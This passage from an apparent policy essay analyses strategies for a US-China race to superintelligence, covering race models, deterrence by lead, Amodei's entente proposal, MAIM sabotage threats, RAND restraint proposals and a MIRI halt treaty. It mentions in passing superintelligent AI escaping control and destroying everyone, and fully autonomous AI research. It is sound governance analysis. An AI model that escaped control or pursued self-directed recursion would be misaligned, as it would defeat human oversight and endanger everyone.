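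A state also has more to lose than a firm. A firm that loses a patent race has wasted its research money, but a state that loses this race might have to obey the winner. Let q be the follower's chance of overtaking if it keeps racing, and let L be what it loses if the other side wins, whether it raced or not. Using the same prize and costs as before, racing beats quitting when

q(100 + L) > 40

| Loss if the other side wins (L) | Chance of overtaking that makes racing worthwhile |
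|---|---|
| 0, as in a patent race | above 40% |
| 300 | above 10% |
| 1,900 | above 2% |

The more a rival fears subjection, the smaller the chance of winning it needs to stay in the race. This is a problem for people who want the lead because superintelligence would bring complete dominance, because the more persuasively they describe that dominance, the less likely China is to drop out. Dodge and Hochberg strongly favour American superiority, but they don't expect China to drop out. They say China knows it is behind in chips and in the largest models, and wants arms control so that it can speed up while everyone else slows down.

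It isn't clear what quitting would look like for China. A firm that stops pursuing a patent can close its laboratory, but China would keep building data centres for its own economy and could later use them for a crash programme.

### Whether it helps to know who is ahead

A lead can deter only rivals who know about it, so the argument holds only if rivals are well informed. Formal models of AI races give mixed results on whether information makes the races safer.

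Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning.

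Take two teams that know each other's ability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. It then gets slightly less than s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Staying behind is better as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, since any more care would prompt the follower to overtake. If enmity is total (e = 1) and the lead is 0.25, the leader's AI ends in disaster three times out of four. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

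This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a bigger lead lets the leader be more cautious. But openly seeking the power to enforce a halt would probably also increase enmity. If the lead doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.4 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

Armstrong and his co-authors also compared teams that knew nobody's ability, only their own, or everyone's. The risk of disaster rose as the teams learned more. A team that learns it is just behind a competitor knows it could take the lead with a small cut in safety, so the leader cuts its own safety to stay ahead.

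In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager changed one assumption, so that a better score raises a team's chance of winning but need not guarantee it. In their model, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, but teams that learn they are close cut corners. Races were usually safer when every team's ability was public than when each team knew only its own. The exception was races in which a slight advantage almost settles who wins.

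Publicity about a lead of years would help the leader, because rivals would see that they couldn't catch up even by cutting corners. If the lead were only a few months, which Aschenbrenner says could be decisive, the same publicity would make the race more reckless.

### Terms worth accepting

Dario Amodei's version relies more on what the leader can offer. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. This would isolate the remaining adversaries until they were better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a stronger opponent. Mateusz singles the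 essay out because most advocates of racing hardly discuss what the United States would do with its lead.

Amodei's offer begins while the race is still on, whereas Aschenbrenner's comes when the United States has nearly won. This timing affects China's incentive to race. In the earlier example, suppose China counts subjection as a loss of 300 but living under American terms as a loss of only 50. If China can still accept the terms after racing and losing, it will race whenever its chance of overtaking is above about 27%, but if it has to stop in time to get them, it will race only when that chance is above about 72%. Aschenbrenner's deal stays open, so China can race until the last moment and still get it.

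A deadline would be hard to enforce, though. Once it had passed, the United States would face a rival with nothing left to gain from peace, and would probably prefer to renew the offer. China could predict this and ignore the deadline. Both calculations also assume that China believes the United States would honor the terms, so the commitment problem remains.

Both men compare their offers to the nuclear bargain of the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and many countries agreed not to build weapons. That bargain is decent evidence that such offers can win over countries that are not in the race. But the Soviet Union, the main rival, built its own bomb during the American atomic monopoly. An entente might likewise attract Brazil or Indonesia without changing China's behavior.

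Amodei still held most of this position in June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He wants a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs and get benefits such as faster approval of new medicines. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but expects the coalition to help contain repressive governments even if that doesn't happen.

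The coalition's entry conditions may put off China, the rival that matters most, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The Chinese Communist Party might see that as a demand to give up its means of staying in power, so the benefits of joining would have to be enormous. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference is a better offer to Beijing, but it gives up the democratic aims that Amodei wants the coalition to serve.

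By September, Amodei wanted to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needs time to keep pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit on AI that improves itself among the follow-up essay's principles for legislation. But Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard. Anthropic, the company he runs, likewise holds that democracies must lead and shouldn't squander their advantage in compute.

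Amodei now proposes using the lead time for safety work, much as Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024. But using up the lead also removes its deterrent effect, unless China slows down too or the remaining lead still looks too large to close. If the United States is 18 months ahead and uses 15 of those months to make its systems safe, China will be only three months behind and will have a strong reason to race.

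### Getting through the dangerous period quickly

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, makes a different argument for speed, one that doesn't require the United States to win. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states know that something transformative is coming but can't judge one another's capabilities, intentions or limits. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba without understanding each other well. A longer period gives states more chances to misjudge one another, so she would rather get through it quickly, provided that others can see what is happening.

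She asks for only moderate openness. Governments and competing companies would need to see information such as test results and the scale of training, but not the models themselves. She expects AGI to serve as "cognitive infrastructure" that helps leaders foresee how sanctions might backfire or how an opponent would interpret a blockade. Governments and companies would run their own systems but test them with common methods, so two hostile states might at least agree on what a move would probably lead to.

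Speed helps only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose the uncertain period would last four years, with a 5% chance of war in each year and so about a 19% chance overall. Cutting the period to two years lowers the overall chance only if the yearly chance stays below about 10%. It could easily rise above that if leaders have weeks to react instead of months.

Kreps's timetable also matters. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would be a long time to live with that kind of uncertainty. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, as Aschenbrenner now expects, that period can't be shortened much, and most of the remaining uncertainty will come from secrecy.

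An enforcing power would need a lot of secrecy, however fast it moved. Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories locked down so that China can't steal the lead. Tools for breaking into Chinese data centres are also of little use once Chinese engineers have studied them. Kreps accepts that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may end up at a disadvantage. She thinks China might see secrecy as a way to get ahead. But she wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon for whoever gets there first, so her argument gives little support to a bid for enforcement capability.

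Governments could also reduce the uncertainty without hurrying. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a RAND strategy that, like Kreps, starts from how little anyone knows about the path to superintelligence. It recommends that the United States keep its options open and, among other things, fund ways to see what AI developers are doing at home and abroad, as well as technology that could verify an agreement if one became possible. These measures seem a more direct way to reduce uncertainty than racing.

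### Surviving until the lead protects anyone

The main objection to this argument is that China can still act before the United States has turned its lead in AI models into working defences. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could make China believe its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", because there will be only a limited time before the leader pulls away for good.

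In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a rival with a motive to attack will do so only if it also decides that attacking is better than the alternative. He describes three ways to influence that decision: protection, threatened retaliation and reassurance.

**Protection** makes an attack less likely to succeed. The leader can harden and hide its facilities, as a rival would, and can also shoot down incoming weapons. The United States starts with an advantage because its AI industry is large and varied. But it has to pay for most of the protection in advance, and private companies may resist the cost. An attacker can also choose any remaining weak point, such as a power line, a chip factory or a researcher. Mueller adds that low odds of success don't deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying. A Chinese cyberattack with a 5% chance of ruining a training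 run might well seem worth the effort.

Mueller notes that protection can include destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival uses them. An enforcing power that did this would start the conflict it hoped to avoid, possibly before it could survive the response.

**Threatened retaliation** deters a rival by convincing it that an attack would do it more harm than good. American nuclear and conventional forces probably rule out a large missile strike on American data centres, since the attacker would be obvious and the reply devastating. Sabotage and hacking are harder to deter because the attacker may hope to remain anonymous and wouldn't expect a nuclear response to a damaged transformer. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not work either, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI industry to cripple the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading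 a rook for a queen. The United States would then have to threaten something worse, but China may find a more severe threat harder to believe.

Reassurance makes peace look better to a rival. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which lacked such reassurance and launched a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would otherwise become desperate. The United States could share technology, let China observe its projects, or even deliberately leave some of its AI infrastructure open to attack so that China could still punish American bad behaviour. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as both sides behave. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that actions count for more than words, so a country that is racing hard will struggle to convince rivals that it is harmless.

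Some measures fit all three approaches. Backup facilities and a better ability to trace cyberattacks to their source don't threaten anyone. Other measures conflict. Most obviously, a country can't make its data centres invulnerable while also leaving them vulnerable enough to reassure rivals.

Mueller advises a country that is leading the race not to oversell the military power of AGI to an insecure rival, but deterrence through a clear lead seems to need the opposite, since it relies on China concluding that resistance is useless. The United States might try to convince China that its lead is too large to close but harmless. A government that only wanted a stronger economy could perhaps manage that, but it is much harder for one that intends to shut down Chinese projects by force.

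Mueller gives one reason why China might not want to attack. It could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. A preventive attack would disrupt this plan. He also doubts that AGI will appear before the 2030s, and expects armies and economies to need more than a few years after that to absorb it, which would give a fast follower plenty of time to catch up.

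But China can wait in that scenario only because it expects to catch up. Katzke and Futerman warned that good security would remove that expectation. A power enforcing a halt would go further and forbid China to follow at all.

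## The cases for mutual threats of sabotage and for mutual restraint

Some writers think no state should try to build the AI power to enforce a halt, however large its lead. Supporters of mutual sabotage threats expect rivals to wreck any such attempt, and want to make that threat an orderly deterrent. Supporters of mutual restraint think threats of sabotage would make war more likely, and want the United States and China to commit to holding back, by promise or treaty.

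### Sabotage as a forecast and as a policy

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the case for threatening sabotage in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

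A country that builds a superintelligence can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI. If it loses control, the AI may destroy everyone, so even the country's allies have reason to worry. Other states therefore have a motive to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these states also have the means, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to bury, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

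That forecast comes with advice that governments should leave their AI projects vulnerable to attack by rivals, and make the threat orderly so that nobody attacks by surprise or by mistake. One could accept the forecast and reject the advice. If China is likely to attack American data centres, the United States might still prefer to fortify them. And if China has no such plans, an American government that followed the advice would encourage a new threat.

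An orderly threat would follow an escalation ladder. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a signed essay that does not speak for the whole institute, David Abecassis describes one that runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that step is enough.

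Hendrycks and Khoja recommend several measures to keep the threat stable:

- States should tell one another which kinds of AI project they would not tolerate, and keep refining these red lines in talks.
- They should make clear how they would escalate, and tie any sabotage to concrete national security interests.
- They should avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.
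- They should let one another verify where AI chips are and inspect data centres, so that they come to depend less on spying.

To make this threat, a state must be able to find a rival's frontier AI project, work out roughly what it is doing and disable it. Enforcing a halt requires those three abilities and a fourth, the ability to withstand retaliation. MAIM works only while neither side has the fourth, because a state that could survive anything its rivals did would have little reason to heed their threats. A government preparing for MAIM would therefore look, for some time, much like one preparing to enforce a halt alone.

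### How likely the forecast is

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that the original paper did not make clear whether it was predicting sabotage or recommending it. In December 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separated the two and broke the prediction into three premises, with China as the state making the threat:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar. Delaney thinks this is about 70% likely.
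2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. Delaney puts this at 60%.
3. If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts this at 60% as well.

Multiplying these numbers gives about a 25% chance that the forecast comes true. The same numbers also give the chances of the other outcomes, which Delaney doesn't list.

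| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States refuses to back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The dangerous outcome is the third row, in which the United States presses on after serious attacks on its AI industry. If Delaney's numbers are right, two confrontations in five end that way. If openly seeking the capability to enforce a halt raised the probability of the first premise to 95% and left the others unchanged, the chance that the United States backs down would rise to 34%, and the chance that it presses on under attack to 23%.

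The table leaves out the result that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the threat works without an attack. Delaney's second premise counts only attacks that cause a delay, although Delaney notes that the United States might choose not to race if it expected that China would attack and that it would then give in. So the 25% is better read as the chance that China could coerce the United States by sabotage than as the chance that deterrence would work.

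The first premise depends on the gap between the two countries' AI. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good as American ones, China would not necessarily lose its place as a great power because of superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American lead was only about six months from 2022 to 2025, and that China could probably steal a model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. Delaney thinks that China may not notice in time if this change is too fast, and that there may be no decisive advantage to fear if it is too slow. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

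Even a frightened China might not attack, because it might fear American retaliation or expect to catch up. Attacking another country's civilian data centres would also be a radical break with how states now behave. But governments take enormous risks to preserve their sovereignty, and the United States has a history of overthrowing governments that challenged its core interests. Delaney considers reassuring China by writing into the specification for American AI that it must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build an AI without that rule. However, a power enforcing a halt would need its AI to break into foreign data centres, and a later government could remove the rule.

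The third premise is more plausible if China offers to stop too. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American ones. The White House could then present a slowdown as its own safety policy, which would be easier than admitting to giving in to sabotage. If China kept racing while it attacked American projects, American hawks would have a much stronger case for fighting on. The United States might also misread the warning, because many of China's past "final warnings" came to nothing.

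Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question, on which Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree. Someone who believes that a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly escape control might support MAIM, accepting some risk of war to prevent that outcome. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger, or that sharing the future with the Chinese Communist Party would be terrible, could reasonably oppose MAIM.

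| | Policies for someone who prefers MAIM | Policies for someone who prefers an American race |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Put them in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people | Harden them, and prepare to spread training across many sites |
| China's beliefs | Make China more worried about a race | Persuade China that the United States won't crush it |
| Military plans | Prepare options for halting a rival's AI | Promise severe retaliation for sabotage |

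A power enforcing a halt would want both the left column's plans for halting a rival and the right column's hardened data centres and promise of retaliation. Its rivals would find that combination more alarming than either set of measures alone.

### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. Their example is a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI by themselves. They think such a project would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, giving rivals time to disrupt it.

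Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. He also doubts that the line is crossed at a clear point, because AI already helps with AI research and will gradually take over more of it. A laboratory might have AI do 60% of its research one year, 80% the next and 95% the year after, without any single step that would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development. That puts the laboratories somewhere in this process, but Beijing can't tell from his statement how close they are to the line.

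Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and without inspections it may be unable to detect a recursion. It would therefore have to threaten things it can see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, to make rivals admit inspectors. Abecassis calls this blackmail and notes that states have reason to resist it.

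Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney says that Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but the uncertainty still makes it more careful.

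These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they involve events that both sides can observe. Everyone would know if the American grid went down, and radar can follow a jet. A data centre that had started a recursion might look the same from outside as it did the week before. A country that had stayed behind the line would know it, but its rival might not, and could attack anyway. Uncertainty about how a rival would respond may make a state cautious, but the state has much less reason for caution if it could be attacked whatever it did.

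Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Those are easier to monitor, and a rival would have time to act. But this line would rule out much of what both countries already do and want to keep doing. It would also change the purpose of the threat from policing the last steps towards superintelligence to preventing advanced AI development altogether.

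### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Soon after the original paper came out, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND raised a more basic difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well pursue the project.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10, and giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage stops the project with probability p and does no other harm, the attempt is worth

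100(1 − p) − 10

The state will give up only if p is above 90%. That threshold falls to 50% if its rivals would also do 40 worth of damage elsewhere, whether or not the sabotage worked. If the state values its rivals stopping their own projects at 40, a believable promise that they will stop would lower the threshold equally, without anyone having to threaten a wider war.

Abecassis makes the first half of this argument using deterrence theory. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that retaliation will outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM starts as denial, which tends to be more stable. But Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state, because developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy and replace lost hardware. To make the threat strong enough, rivals would have to move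 towards punishment, which is more likely to start a war. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. These exercises are a small sample of games played by people, as Abecassis says, but they suggest that sabotage could permanently slow AI development without stopping it.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates two other objections from the RAND commentary. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also says the threat of attack might encourage both sides to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to block the attack.

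Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat might persuade it to use less risky methods than a recursion. It would also have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. If it refused inspections and fortified everything despite repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know what kind of state they were facing. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would accept all these consequences.

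This is a weaker claim than saying that no state would dare bid for dominance. It also creates a problem, because fortifying a data centre is treated as evidence of hostile intentions, yet any government that expects sabotage has good reason to do it. The United States might put its chips underground whether it was being cautious or aggressive.

### What happens after the first attack

Sabotage can provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that living with an American superintelligence is less dangerous than attacking a data centre and risking such a response. In that case, the threat of sabotage might not deter the United States from building one.

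The RAND analysts worry more about how constant readiness to attack would affect both governments. Each would examine the other's AI projects with what they call "an intensity verging on paranoia", looking for a threshold that nobody can define. Either might attack because of a mistaken report. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his account, peace depended on both sides having a secure second-strike force, so that neither could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM would make attacking first the official policy.

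Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM, and agreed escalation ladders and inspections could at least reduce the confusion. They also object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. It does not need retaliation, they argue, because its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds, and a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

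MAIM's proponents are right that a race is dangerous without it, and most of the critics agree. But the proponents also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line and that worse will follow, which works only if the rival knows who attacked and why. A secret attack is safer for the attacker but conveys little. If China secretly burned down an American data centre, Washington might blame an accident, a criminal gang or the wrong country, and none of those explanations would lead it to negotiate with Beijing.

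The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. An American government that sought AI power only to enforce a halt would probably see itself as defending everyone, as would a Chinese government that sabotaged that effort. Each would treat the other's self-defence as proof of bad intentions.

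### Restraint and resilience

Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would first formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also be open about its plans and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others.

Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for promises to be enough, so the rest of his strategy is meant to make an attack unnecessary or useless. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI so that it is less likely to panic. It would keep investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society harder to damage, with stronger cybersecurity, better-protected infrastructure, and plans for working through a disaster. This would include dispersing, hiding and defending AI facilities so that no rival could hope to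 destroy them in a first strike.

The strategy depends on a view of how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, with much faster progress in some fields than in others. New discoveries would take years to test and manufacture, so no country could suddenly disarm the rest. The more urgent dangers would come from terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control, and attacking another country's data centres would do little to prevent them. He also sees no sign that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden strategic defeat.

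He acknowledges that this could change if a single profound threshold appeared. An open bid for enforcement capability could persuade rivals that such a threshold existed. Even if the forecast of gradual change were correct, their fear that it was wrong would make the promise not to attack harder to keep.

Mazarr's goal of not falling behind could also bring back the security dilemma. Two countries can both avoid being far behind, but a government that wants a margin for error may think it needs a comfortable lead, which only one of them can have.

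Resilient Equilibrium also offers little to people who want a halt. It would reduce the motive for war between the United States and China while both continued to develop more powerful AI. If that AI later proved impossible to control, the two countries would already have promised not to stop each other by force. They would also have hidden some facilities to protect them from a first strike, which would make a halt harder for inspectors to verify, whereas MAIM would keep those facilities exposed.

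A second RAND proposal needs even less cooperation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid a strategic disaster and leave future leaders as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

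The United States could do this without trusting China, which makes it easier to adopt than a treaty. If it worked, it would weaken the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything, which Frelinger and Mueller think drives an all-out race. But China would have to judge whether American countermeasures were purely defensive, since a system that can neutralise Chinese weapons might also protect an American attack.

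### Keeping military AI recognisable

In their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an agreement that doesn't require control of AI itself. An "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies, would set common rules for putting AI into weapons. The rules would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. For example, military systems might have to use special chips, carry a digital watermark, run on isolated networks or produce explanations of their decisions that inspectors could check.

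Vaynman and Volpe draw a precedent from rockets. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos so they would survive an attack, while the space launchers stayed above ground. This made the two much easier to tell apart, although nobody had done it to help arms control. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could deliberately make military and civilian AI easier to tell apart, and that they should start before AI becomes too deeply embedded in both weapons and civilian life.

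The cartel would give companies commercial reasons to join. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. Governments could likewise refuse to buy AI from companies that didn't follow the cartel's rules, and members could make compliance a condition for sharing military AI with their allies.

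A watermark would be most useful for systems that their owners are willing to declare. It would confirm that a marked system is military, but an unmarked one could be either civilian or a military system that a cheating state has not declared. The cartel would therefore need audits, which would be hardest for the tools an enforcing power wants most. Vaynman and Volpe themselves note that software for defending a network can share the same architecture as software for attacking one.

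They also set conditions that make the proposal a poor fit for a race to dominance: any secret lead must be short, cheating must bring only a limited advantage, and being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its adversaries. If any of these assumptions changed much, they say, the incentives to cheat could become too strong for any agreement. So the cartel could help keep a manageable rivalry stable, but it can't restrain a state that believes a secret project would let it dictate to everyone else. Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that a single dominant state could set the rules alone, because too many countries and companies can develop AI.

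### A halt that both powers enforce

MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty for that more dangerous situation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others.

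The agreement would draw its lines at compute, as Abecassis had recommended for deterrence. Training an AI model takes a certain number of basic arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The draft sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could still use existing models, but anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

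Limits on compute would not work for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. Verifying the ban would involve interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues regret the need for the ban but see no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous.

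A joint halt would change the incentives for the United States and China, because neither would have to stop its own projects while the other gained a decisive advantage. Inspectors would have access to chips in both countries. Most importantly, the coalition could begin with existing inspection methods and intelligence agencies, without having to build a superintelligence to enforce the halt.

The two countries would still have reasons to distrust each other. The agreement leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI safely, but this means a country could break the agreement and quickly resume training. Dismantling the chips and factories would give much longer warning, perhaps a decade or more, but at a far higher economic cost. Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion that China wants arms control to catch up would also apply, since Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement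 would give up the American lead.

If one side did break out, the other could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, by disrupting the project. In this respect the treaty resembles MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual threats will lead to verification and enforceable agreements, while Scher and colleagues start with an agreement and keep force in reserve. The order matters because, under the treaty, both sides would already have agreed what counts as a violation and would have inspectors to look for it, so an attack would be less likely to result from a misunderstanding.

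Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a deal. They propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures, then moving towards a full halt as political support grows. The treaty is therefore a poor answer to a crisis next year, unless fear of superintelligence spreads very quickly.

### States outside the coalition

If the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to Scher and colleagues. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to stop countries that never agreed to its rules, first by denying them chips and imposing sanctions, and then by disrupting their projects if necessary. To those countries, the coalition would be a power imposing a halt on them, just as a single enforcing country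 would be.

Root's game model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) suggests that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create the conditions for the leaders to cooperate against the spread of AGI. This cooperation would also protect the leaders' position.

Countries outside the coalition would have less to fear from it than China would from a unilateral American bid, because its members, including the United States and China, would accept the same limits on training that they imposed on countries such as India and Brazil. The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would reassure outsiders less, because its members could impose stricter rules on everyone else than on themselves. Vaynman and Volpe model it partly on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members denied India sensitive nuclear technology until 2008, though India still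 tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Even under equal limits, the coalition's members would keep an advantage over the countries they police. The United States and China would still have most of the chips and experienced researchers, and their council could raise the thresholds or end the halt when it suited them. An outsider that had obeyed for ten years would then be further behind than when it started. This is the same commitment problem, except that the two leading powers now make the promise together. Giving other countries seats on the council would help, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the number of decision makers small so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

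Russia would be the hardest case. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete in the race. A real halt would remove much of that motive, since there would be no American superintelligence to fear. But it would also make a secret Russian project more valuable, because nobody else would be racing. If the coalition found such a project and Russia refused to close it, the United States and China would have to decide whether to attack a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Russia might reasonably doubt that they would stay united long enough to do it.

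## When attacking first is rational for the rival

A war over AI would do so much damage that both sides should be able to find a deal they prefer to fighting. If China had a 40% chance of winning a war against the United States, it could accept somewhat less than 40% of whatever was in dispute and still be better off, because it would avoid the costs of the war. The United States would also gain from that deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments that understand this sometimes fight anyway.

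He finds two convincing reasons. One is that a government may know more about its own strength than its opponent does and have no safe way to prove it. Before the war of 1904, many Russians looked down on the Japanese army. They had no reason to believe Japan if it said its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A Chinese hacking unit that had found a way into American data centres would have the same difficulty, because the Americans would close it as soon as they saw it.

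The other reason is the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies both reasons to the period before one state builds a superintelligence and describes the commitment problem as the greater danger.

A dispute over a halt might also leave no room for compromise, since a country is either free to build frontier AI or it isn't. Fearon accepts that such disputes could cause wars in principle, but he thinks states can usually find something else to trade. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that states could make a deal even over something they can't divide. They could draw lots, with odds that matched their chances in a war, and avoid the fighting. But the loser would refuse to accept the result, so the obstacle is again a commitment problem.

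### The peace that the rival would have to accept

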